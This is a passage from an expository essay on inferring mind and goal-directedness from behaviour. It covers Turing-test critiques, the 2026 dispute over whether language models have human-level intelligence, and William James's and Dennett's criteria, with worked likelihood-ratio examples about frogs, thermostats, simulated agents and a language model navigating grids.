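Block expected people to think less of a machine once they learned that it used a lookup table. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, tested whether people care about the program that produces a behavior. They taught volunteers a simple visual programming language, which most could follow although 60% had never programmed. The volunteers then watched pairs of videos in which two programs steered a robot through the same maze, with the code shown alongside.

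Each pair of programs differed in one main respect. One program might reach the goal in fewer steps, have shorter code, or be able to solve many mazes besides the one in the video. In this last kind of pair, both robots made the same moves, so only the code showed that one program could, for instance, handle right turns and the other could not.

The first experiment had 198 participants, who chose the "better" program. The second used many more programs and kept 323 participants for analysis. Half of the recruits chose the better program, and the rest chose the one that would solve more mazes. The table shows how often people chose the program named in the first column.

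| Program | First experiment, "better" | Second experiment, "better" | Second experiment, "solves more mazes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Shorter code | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Able to solve more mazes | 62% | 62% | 63% |

Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people are "intuitive cognitivists", who value the program as well as the behaviour. The results support a modest version of this claim. When two robots had made identical moves, participants had to choose between them based on the code alone, so even a slight interest in the code would have pushed the figures above 50%. Nearly two in five participants chose the less capable program, perhaps because it was hard to tell from the code what each program could do.

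The researchers also did not ask whether either robot thought or understood anything. People may call a short program better because it is neat. To test Block's expectation more directly, researchers could ask people whether a machine is intelligent, show them how it works and then ask again. Even then, the answers would show how people use the word "intelligent", and people could be wrong about what a lookup table lacks.

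### Questions that only a human life could answer

A machine can fail a comparison with people even if it has the process being tested for. French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that any machine that had not lived a human life would fail a properly conducted Turing test, even if it were intelligent.

French's method uses what he calls *subcognitive questions*, which draw on the many associations that people build up without noticing. The interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugly" would be, from 1 to 10, for a glamorous actress or for a child's teddy bear. Most people would think it a terrible name for the actress and a good one for the bear, perhaps because it sounds like "fluffy" and "cuddly". The interrogator might also ask how nice a hospital corridor smells, or how good a hiding place dry leaves would make.

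Before the test, the interrogator puts a long list of such questions to a random sample of people and records the spread of their answers. Both players then answer the same list, and the interrogator picks the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's. French also suggests small physical experiments. In one, a person puts their palms together, folds down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and tries to separate the tips of the ring fingers. People can't do this, but a player without human hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles to predict that.

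French thought that a machine could answer only from experience or because somebody had programmed in the answer, and nobody could program in answers to an endless supply of questions. Language models instead learn from an immense amount of writing by people who have smelled hospital corridors and named teddy bears. That writing can also include descriptions of the trick with the ring fingers. A model may still get a new question about the body wrong, but lacking a human life no longer guarantees that it will fail. Jones and Bergen's results do not test French's claim directly, because their interrogators mostly made small talk and did not work through a list of questions with known human answers.

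His scoring method has another weakness. Suppose people's ratings of each smell typically differ from the average by about 2 points. A machine that always gives the average rating would not differ from it at all, so an interrogator who chose the player nearest the average would pick the machine over a typical person. To avoid this, the interrogator would also have to check that a player's answers differ from the average as much as a real person's do.

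French did not think failing his questions was a sign of low intelligence. A person with eyes on their knees would give odd answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles. People from other cultures, or with disabilities, might fail too. French compared Turing's test to a test of strength that requires lifting a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody can, so the test is useless for finding out who is strong.

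### Shy machines and machines that are too good

Kary and Mahner's shy computer fails for a different reason. Its life depends on the test, and it freezes under the pressure. Its silence looks just like that of a computer with nothing to say, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People who are fully awake but paralysed are a real and much more serious case.

The example counts against anyone who treats failure as proof that a machine does not think, but not against Turing, who accepted that a thinking machine might fail. To address the problem, a tester can check whether silence means anything for this specimen, for example by questioning it on several occasions when nothing is at stake, or by letting it respond in another way.

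A machine may also fail because it does better than people. Perfect arithmetic would reveal a machine in Turing's game, just as the chimpanzee Ayumu's higher scores at the shortest exposure distinguished him from the students.

A difference from human performance, such as a program's never misspelling, counts against an animal or machine only if the question is whether it does the task as people do. A pocket calculator easily passes a test of whether it can multiply, but its speed is a reason to doubt that it multiplies as a schoolchild does. Its success also shows no ability beyond arithmetic. An investigator who wants to see everything a machine can do should not also ask it to pass as human, because the machine could then be more likely to pass by performing below its ability.

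### Comparing animals and machines with an idealised human

The human standard may itself be wrong. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, uses *anthropofabulation* for a combination of two mistakes, defining a mental process by human performance and exaggerating how well humans usually perform. An animal then fails a standard that most people would not meet most of the time.

Buckner's main example is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. In some competitive situations, chimpanzees respond appropriately to what others can see, but they mostly fail to do so in cooperative ones. Sceptics such as Povinelli say that real theory of mind requires reasoning abstractly about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people do not rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. If so, the definition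 excludes much of what people do when they understand each other.

Buckner distinguishes the standards by adding plus signs to *ms*, the sceptics' symbol for representing a mental state. Plain *ms* leaves the required reliability vague, *ms+* requires typical human performance, and *ms++* requires the best that humans can do. An animal might have *ms* without *ms++*, and lower reliability may even suit its needs. A subordinate animal that flees at every possible sign of anger will often flee unnecessarily, but it will rarely stay for an attack that could kill it.

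Human memory is largely a reconstruction, and people can feel that they remember events that never happened. Some researchers have held that true episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, requires consciously replaying the original experience. If they insist that the replay be faithful, they may have to deny episodic memory to many people as well as to scrub jays and chimpanzees.

Buckner objects to assuming without argument that only the highest human form of an ability deserves the name, though he has no objection to researchers studying that form. He recommends Hume's rule that the same hypothesis should apply to people and animals, so that any doubt about an animal's performance also applies to the same performance in a person. Under this rule, the chimpanzees still fail the cooperative tests, but their failure no longer shows that they lack every form of theory of mind.

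In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related mistakes in testing language models. One is to overlook an incidental obstacle that makes a model fail even though it has the ability being tested. The other is to deny that a model has a real ability merely because its method differs from the one people use.

A test of grammar shows how unequal preparation can distort a comparison between people and language models. Researchers had tested both on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, in which a verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. The models did worse, but the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few worked examples, still much less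 than the people's training, they did better than the people had. The earlier failure was therefore poor evidence that models cannot handle such sentences, though the later success does not show that they handle them as people do.

### The 2026 dispute over performance and process

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks answered yes. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Daily Nous reports their argument that people infer understanding in others from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads. They want to apply the same standard to machines.

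Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is passing a Turing test and holding an adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads, the international contests for school students, and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels. They wrote before AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics that autumn.

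They also reject several demands that no person could meet, such as perfect accuracy or mastery of every subject. They answer critics who point out that language models confidently state falsehoods by noting that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Buckner makes much the same correction on behalf of animals. But the comparison with people shows only that mistakes as such do not rule out intelligence. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects that language models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and a different pattern of errors is some evidence of a different process.

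Others question what the comment set out to prove. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and finds its question more troublesome than its answer. Another Daily Nous commenter, Daniel Story, notes that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls requiring a body a human-centred bias. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body.

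Konigsberg's paper, which followed in April, makes the more basic objection that any output could come from many different mechanisms. A model might solve a mathematical problem by breaking it into parts and applying rules, by recalling a nearly identical problem, or by exploiting some quirk in the wording. A score doesn't distinguish between these, so it is evidence that the model can produce right answers but not that it reasons.

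Konigsberg adds that people do not judge one another by behaviour alone. When someone complains of pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, grew up learning what pain is and shares the listener's evolutionary history. Maudlin agrees that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is relevant, and that considering this is not mere prejudice.

That several mechanisms could produce an answer does not make them equally likely, however. The probability of a right answer from a model that does not reason is an average over the ways it might work:

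P(right answer, if no reasoning) = sum of [P(mechanism, if no reasoning) × P(right answer, if that mechanism)]

Suppose that a model that does not reason has a 70% chance of relying on memory and a 30% chance of relying on quirks of wording. On a familiar problem, memory might give the right answer 95% of the time and quirks 60% of the time, so the model would be right about 85% of the time overall. If a reasoning model would be right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of reasoning is only about 1.1. On a new kind of problem, memory might succeed 5% of the time and quirks 30%, so the model that does not reason would be right 12.5% of the time. If a reasoning model would be right 90% of the time, the ratio is 7.2. A right answer can therefore be good evidence of reasoning if the investigator chooses a problem that memory and quirks of wording are unlikely to solve.

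Konigsberg's own examples confirm that behaviour can provide evidence about the process behind an answer. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed. The timing revealed something about the process that the answers alone did not. For AI, Konigsberg proposes comparing a model's performance on familiar kinds of problem with new content and new kinds of problem with familiar content. He expects a model that reasons to find the first easy and the second hard, and a model that memorises to do the opposite.

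The comment and Konigsberg disagree less about behaviour than they seem to, because both regard it as indispensable. Konigsberg wants better-chosen behavioural tests alongside studies of what happens inside the model. He also wants investigators to disable parts of a model to see what stops working, and to follow how its abilities develop during training.

Konigsberg's evidence against existing models calls for some caution. In a 2023 study, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Konigsberg infers that the models were matching patterns, because a person who understands arithmetic would not be confused. But irrelevant numbers confuse many schoolchildren. The researchers would need to give people the same altered problems before treating the drop as evidence that a model does not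 reason. Results for models from 2023 are also of little use in judging those of late 2026.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to the comment on different grounds. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without attributing intelligence to them.

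This seems to confuse what a model learned to do with how it does it. A model that learned to predict text might predict the last line of a proof by recall or by reasoning. Bergen himself says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Similarly, a complete description of nerve cells would not show that people never reason, because it might describe how they reason.

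Evidence about the process can mislead too, if the investigator is wrong about which process matters. *AI and Consciousness* discusses theories on which a mental state becomes conscious when the system represents that state to itself. Any machine that reads the contents of its own memory arguably does something like this. If that were enough, most computers would already be conscious, and an investigator would find the supposed sign of consciousness inside an ordinary laptop.

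## Comparing a specimen with a stone

The inverse-Turing criterion involves comparing a specimen with mindless things. William James gave the classic version in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, and researchers have since turned it into formulas.

### Fixed ends and varying means

James began with iron filings, which fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it as if they loved it. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo also goes straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way. A frog and air bubbles trapped under a jar differ in the same respect.

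Iron filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident, whereas Romeo has a fixed end, reaching Juliet, and can keep changing his path to it. William James therefore made "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" his criterion of mind. He wrote that people attribute no mind to sticks and stones because they move only when pushed, and then with no sign of choice.

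A useful result is not enough to meet the criterion. Plants grow and animals digest their food, and both processes help to keep them alive, but most people put them down to automatic machinery. James wanted to know whether the result stays the same when the circumstances change. His examples suggest a procedure:

1. Name the end that the specimen seems to pursue, such as reaching air.
2. Block the usual path to it, but leave another way open.
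3. See whether the specimen reaches the same end by different means.
4. Repeat the test with other obstacles.

The choice of obstacle matters because some mindless things get round obstacles too. A stream flows round a boulder and still reaches the sea, but it never climbs a bank to reach lower ground on the other side. The jar is a good obstacle because the frog can reach the air only by first swimming away from it.

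Using several obstacles can make the evidence much stronger. With the earlier invented figures, one escape from the jar has a likelihood ratio of 8. If success on each of two other obstacles also had a ratio of 8, all three successes together would have a ratio of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. This assumes that a mindless thing would succeed at each obstacle by a separate accident. If one inherited reflex could overcome all three, the second and third successes would add very little evidence.

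### The frog that wipes off acid

A nineteenth-century quarrel about frogs centred on an inherited reflex of this kind. When a physiologist cuts a frog's spinal cord off from its brain, the animal lives on but stops breathing and swallowing. It lies flat on its belly and, if turned onto its back, stays there.

In James's account, an experimenter hangs such a frog up by the nose and puts acid on its skin. If the acid is on the breast, both forelegs rub it. If the acid is on a knee, the foot on that side wipes it off. If the experimenter has cut off that foot, the stump makes useless movements. Many frogs then pause, "as if for deliberation", and quickly wipe the place with the other foot.

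The frog passes under James's procedure. Although it has no working brain, it reaches the same end by another means after losing its usual one.

The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and his ally George Henry Lewes concluded that the spinal cord has a mind of sorts. They argued that if acid set off the right leg mechanically, losing the right foot would leave the stump waving in the air and the left leg still, just as pulling a shotgun's right trigger doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. The philosopher Otto Liebmann argued similarly about human brains that a slow clock never notices its error and tries to correct it, whereas a person who says that twice four is two may notice the mistake at once.

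The frog may pause because the acid stays on its skin while the stump waves about, and the irritation has to build up before it sets off the other leg as well. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the frog notices a mistake. A gun with its second trigger wired to fire whenever the first barrel failed would behave in much the same way. James also reports that the frog's movements vary so little that they resemble those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when someone pulls a string.

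Injured people provide another kind of evidence. A man with a severed spinal cord draws his feet away when someone tickles them, yet he can tell us that he feels nothing. His cord can evidently produce a purposeful movement without his feeling the tickle. But, as James notes, some writers held that a feeling accompanies even such reflexes, though the person is unaware of it. If so, the man's report describes only what reaches his brain. Other writers concluded instead that consciousness contributes nothing even to voluntary acts.

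Further experiments could not easily settle this. The biologist T. H. Huxley's *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870) describes how a frog's attached leg pulls away when someone burns or pinches the foot, while a severed leg stays still. Pinching the foot of an attached leg also has no effect if the experimenter has cut the main nerve in the thigh. Both sides could accept that the movement depends on a connection to the spinal cord.

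According to *The curious case of the decapitated frog*, the dispute remained deadlocked because each side's intuitions were compatible with all the experiments. Taking purposeful behaviour as a mark of consciousness meant calling a headless frog conscious, while rejecting that mark soon led, as Huxley showed, to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. The argument ended when one side's intuitions supported a programme of physiological research that came to seem more fruitful. Both sides expected the frog to switch feet, so the likelihood ratio for that observation could not favour either.

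### Learning from experience

George Romanes proposed a stricter test, partly because of reflexes like these. In a passage from *Animal Intelligence* reprinted as *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, he says he does not attribute minds to rivers or the wind because they are too unlike his own body and always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A living thing that appears to choose is a better candidate, but the man with the severed spinal cord shows that apparent choice can be a reflex.

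Romanes therefore asked whether an organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" as a result of its own experience. Heredity can equip an animal to use a second foot when the first fails, but he argued that it cannot have provided in advance for changes that depend on what happens to one individual during its life.

An investigator could apply this test by repeatedly putting acid on the same frog. A frog that learned would gradually stop waving its stump and use the other foot straight away. A frog that made the same useless movements on the fiftieth trial as on the first would still pass James's test but fail Romanes's.

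The argument is weak because heredity can provide a general mechanism for learning, just as an engineer can build one into a machine. Some household thermostats record when people turn up the heating and start it earlier the next day. Romanes would exclude them because they are not alive, but he requires life because he demands some likeness to his own body, so his test is partly a comparison with a human being. It can also produce false negatives, since an animal might feel pain and still respond to it in a fixed, inherited way.

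### Dennett's lectern

James and Romanes looked for particular kinds of behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks instead what an observer gains by assuming that a thing has a mind. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what the thing will do.

- **The physical stance** uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the stove.
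- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as it should. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. This seems to count far too many things as believers, a problem he raises himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, then it should stay put, which is what it does.

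He rejects the lectern because the prediction adds nothing to what everyone already knew, which is that it would stay where it was. The observer simply chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit that fact. A chess player, by contrast, usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can therefore rule out most of the moves in advance.

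One objection is that the gain from attributing beliefs depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would gain no more from attributing beliefs to people than an engineer does from attributing them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market. Anyone who tracked only the movements would not see what they have in common.

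The reply makes a good case that such patterns exist whether or not anyone needs them for prediction, but it does not show that they always come from a mind. Dennett recalls an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground", and he grants that the strategy works a little even in such cases. The difference between lightning and a chess player is then one of degree, so a way to measure it would help.

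### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison of predictions into a calculation. They call a system an *agent* when they describe it by the goal it pursues, and a *device* when they describe it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate which description makes its behaviour more probable.

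They give three examples. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would take a huge list of numbers to describe fully as a device, but "it wants to win" is a short description.

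If the investigator starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent, given behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

Nobody knows in advance which goal an agent has or which rule a device follows. Each probability on the right is therefore a weighted average over many possible goals or rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a best step towards it most of the time. Each possible device followed a fixed rule that set its next move based on what was directly in front of it and what its last move had been. There are 24 combinations of these facts and four possible moves for each, which makes about 10¹⁴ rules, including one that turns the triangle whenever there is a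 wall ahead.

In one test the triangle went straight to a balloon. That exact series of moves had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent description and about 1 in 77 million under the device description. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 940 in favour of an agent, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940 ÷ 941, or 99.9%. The table compares this path with three others.

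| What the triangle did | Better description | Likelihood ratio in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The roundabout path gives stronger evidence than the direct one, probably because it is longer. The random path resembles neither an agent's path nor a device's, but the calculation allows only those two options and results in a 92% probability for the device.

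The mindless thing used for comparison here is a fixed rule of reaction, which is a much harder standard to beat than a stone. A simple rule explained a wall-following triangle's path far better than the idea that the triangle wanted something, though it might have seemed to.

The result also depends on which agents and devices the investigator includes. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues included only agents with fixed goals, the device description won easily. When they also allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description won by an even larger margin.

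The choice of devices matters just as much. The agents in these calculations knew the layout of the whole grid, while the devices could detect only the square in front of them. If each balloon gave off a smell, a device that moved towards the strongest one might go straight to a balloon, as an agent would, but no such device was among the 10¹⁴. The ratio of 940 is therefore evidence against only one family of simple mechanisms.

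### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but compares pursuing a goal with choosing at random. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by treating all its options as equally likely.

To make the comparison, they need to know how something that pursued the goal would behave. They do not assume that it would always succeed. For each level of success, they take the most random pattern of choices that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single decision, that pattern is:

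P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β is the strength of the preference for better options. At zero, the choice is random, and as β rises, the best option becomes more and more likely. The measure uses the β that best predicts what the system does. If there are n options:

MEG = average of log P(option chosen) − log(1 ÷ n)

The main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that cheese has a value of +1 and no cheese has a value of −1.

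1. The best-fitting β is about 0.69, because it makes the formula predict the cheese 80% of the time.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, using natural logarithms.
3. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG for getting cheese.

A mouse that always went to the cheese and a mouse that always ran away from it would both score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, because the measure does not distinguish seeking from avoiding.

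MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance, so it converts easily into a likelihood ratio. If the mouse chose the cheese in 8 of 10 runs, the ratio would be 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or about 7. If it chose the cheese all 10 times, the ratio would be 1,024.

They also tested simulated agents that had to reach a goal in a windy grid without going over a cliff. As they made the agents' moves more random, the scores fell towards zero. Scores for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the agents still behaved as well as possible. There were now more ways to reach the goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence of pursuing it. By the same reasoning, a difficult obstacle is a better test for James's frog than an easy one.

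A coin-toss is a poor model of a stone, however, because stones are very predictable. Suppose a stone at the top of a ridge always rolls down the steeper side. If an investigator counts the two sides as its options and rolling down the steeper one as its goal, the stone scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' comparison could avoid this mistake by including the rule "roll down the steeper side" among its devices. On its own, MEG only separates orderly behaviour from random behaviour, and many mindless things are orderly.

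The score also depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. Almost any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score if its goal is defined as doing whatever it does, so it would be pointless to score a language model for the goal of producing its own text. An investigator can also overlook a system's actual goal and give it too low a score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a system has no goals.

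### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) made the lectern problem more precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They proved within their mathematical framework that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, if a goal will be reached whatever the system does, anything it does is a perfect way to pursue that goal. The fact that a system can be interpreted this way is therefore no evidence that it has a mind.

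*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's internal changes are consistent with updating beliefs about hidden facts and acting on those beliefs as well as possible, rather than which description predicts better. POMDPs are decision problems in which an agent cannot observe everything that matters. The test demands more than outward success, but an investigator must know how the system works inside to apply it.

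Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goals can be objective. One of their examples puts a "cheese-craving stone" in the mouse's place. The stone cannot move, so it does as well as any immobile thing could. MEG gives it a score of zero because nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese. They reply that zero is also the highest score the stone could get, so it does not show that the stone lacks the goal.

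This seems a minor problem, because there is no evidence about the stone's wants, and a score of zero can indicate that. They mention another approach that may deal with it more directly. In 2025 Tom Everitt and other researchers proposed first finding out what a system can do, and then how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. An investigator can separate some of these by changing the food or feeding the mouse first, but finer distinctions will always remain. They conclude that a measurement shows how well a particular model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

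The objection shows that behaviour may never single out one exact goal. The mouse is still a better candidate than the stone, because it responds to the position of the food whichever version of the goal we choose, and the stone does not. Dennett also accepts that two interpretations may fit about equally well, but adds that how well each one predicts is still a matter of fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would help to choose between interpretations, partly because of an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A program that examined the networks' internal settings did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

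Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a single larger language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to find its way through grids of various sizes and recorded its internal activity. From that activity they recovered a rough map, including the positions of the model and its goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map. Much of the difference in results may be because they read activity during the task, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard looked at fixed settings.

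Their behavioural tests resemble James's procedure. When they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, the model did about as well as before. In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A person who had just solved several locked-door puzzles might make the same mistake, but the result suggests that the sight of a key partly triggered the model's behaviour, whether or not the key helped it reach its goal. An investigator who tested only the locked door would have missed this. James's procedure would therefore benefit from a fifth step, in which the investigator makes the means useless and checks whether the specimen stops using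 it.

Arghal and colleagues measured how close the model came to a perfect route-finder, rather than how much it differed from a stone. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses Dennett's criterion to argue that if treating AI systems as agents is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what they do, this is at least good evidence that they really are agents. A critic can answer that talk of agency is only a convenient shorthand for a mechanism.

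### Thermostats and slime moulds

The critic's usual example is the thermostat. Unlike a stone, it responds to the temperature and keeps a room comfortable as the weather changes. McGregor and colleagues note that researchers have long disagreed about whether such simple feedback systems are agents or only behave like them.

James's procedure can exclude the simplest thermostats. If the boiler breaks, a person who is cold lights a fire or puts on a coat, but an ordinary thermostat keeps signaling the broken boiler, just as James's filings keep pressing against the card. An engineer can easily add a second boiler and a switch that turns it on when the first one fails. The improved system passes because it reaches the same end by different means.

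Dennett imagines taking such improvements much further. His thermostat can see people shivering, work out from its location that the weather is probably cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The original device could have controlled the water level in a tank instead, since nothing about it was specific to heat. As the thermostat gains more ways of detecting and responding to cold, it could do fewer other jobs without changes. Dennett thinks that at some point it really has beliefs about the room. People who find this implausible can accept every step in the engineering and still deny that any of them gives the thermostat a mind.

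Slime moulds raise the same difficulty among living things. *Physarum polycephalum* spreads through damp places as one huge cell with no nervous system. In a maze with food at two points, it can withdraw from the dead ends and leave a single tube along the shortest route, which a stone cannot do. *Interrogating artificial agency* explains that the philosopher Tyler Burge counts some single-celled organisms as agents when the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. But Burge's primitive agents need not have minds, so someone who counts the slime mould as an agent can still deny that it wants food.

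The comparison with a stone overstates the evidence in these cases because a stone is too narrow a sample of mindless things. Suppose a careful person at the controls would keep a room at a steady temperature on 90% of winter nights, and a room containing only a stone would stay steady on 1%. A steady room then has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of a mind at the controls. But a thermostat might keep the room steady on 99% of nights. If the thermostat has no mind and is the most likely alternative to a person, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9.

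Even if stones are mindless, which some philosophers doubt, the thermostat is a hard case. Wasserman (2018), in *Are there minding machines?*, quotes James's own complaint that psychologists too readily infer the same process from similar results. Wasserman recommends varying one condition over many values and comparing the whole pattern of responses. This method can help distinguish a frog from a thermostat, provided the investigator also tests automata that pursue fixed ends.

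## Checking whether a mindless mechanism could do the same

Almost any animal or machine behaves differently from a stone, so this comparison is an easy test to pass. The next step is to give the same test to more sophisticated mindless mechanisms and see whether they do equally well.

### Why a stone is too easy to beat

Suppose that an investigator puts a specimen behind a barrier 20 times, with food on the far side, and that it gets round in 12 of the trials. In this invented example, a specimen that seeks the food would succeed 80% of the time. An inert object would succeed 5% of the time, when a gust of wind happened to carry it round. If the trials are independent, each success multiplies the odds on goal-seeking by 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. The likelihood ratio for all 20 trials is:

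(0.8 ÷ 0.05)¹² × (0.2 ÷ 0.95)⁸ ≈ 1,100,000,000

That is about a billion to one in favour of goal-seeking. But something that wandered about at random might get round the barrier 55% of the time. Against this rival, the same 20 trials give:

(0.8 ÷ 0.55)¹² × (0.2 ÷ 0.45)⁸ ≈ 0.14

The evidence now favours wandering by about 7 to 1. The table shows why both results are correct.

| Explanation | Chance of success in one trial | Chance of exactly 12 successes in 20 |
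|---|---|---|
| Seeks the food | 80% | 2.2% |
| Wanders at random | 55% | 16% |
| Inert | 5% | About 2 in 100 billion |

Goal-seeking explains the result badly, but the inert object explains it so much worse that goal-seeking looks certain if those are the only two options. An investigator who also considers wandering, and starts out thinking all three explanations are equally likely, should end up 88% confident in wandering and 12% in goal-seeking.

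Even this depends on how good a goal-seeker the investigator assumes. A clumsy one that succeeded 60% of the time would have an 18% chance of exactly 12 successes, close to the wanderer's 16%. It would take many more trials of the same kind to tell the two apart. Removing the food would be quicker, since a wanderer would get round the barrier just as often without it.

### The electric dog

One way to find a better mindless explanation for a behavior is to build a machine that does the same thing. In the 1910s the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. made a machine that people called an electric dog. It was a box about three feet long on three wheels, with two large lenses at the front like eyes. Behind each lens was a selenium cell, which responds electrically to light. When light fell on only one cell, an electromagnet turned the rear wheel until the light reached the other cell too. When both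 cells were equally lit, the machine drove straight ahead. It would follow a hand torch around a room at about three feet per second.

The physiologist Jacques Loeb used Hammond's machine to argue that there was no more reason to attribute the movement of moths and other animals towards light to sensation, pleasure or curiosity than to explain the machine's movements that way. He held that light from one side changes the tension of the muscles on that side, which turns the animal until both eyes receive the same amount of light. The machine worked on the same principle.

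The machine shows that following a light requires no sensation, so the behaviour is very weak evidence of sensation. Because the machine's design was based on Loeb's theory, it could confirm only that the proposed mechanism was enough to produce the behaviour, not that a moth works the same way.

Loeb's better evidence came from animals. Bradley Patten had tested blowfly larvae, which crawl away from light, by placing them between two lamps and measuring thousands of their trails. When the lamps were equally bright, the larvae crawled almost exactly at right angles to the line between them. When one lamp was half as bright as the other, they veered about 20 degrees towards the dimmer side, and the angle grew steadily with the difference in brightness. Loeb contrasted such paths with that of a person lost in the dark who sees two lighted houses, who would walk to one of them rather than to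 a point between them.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

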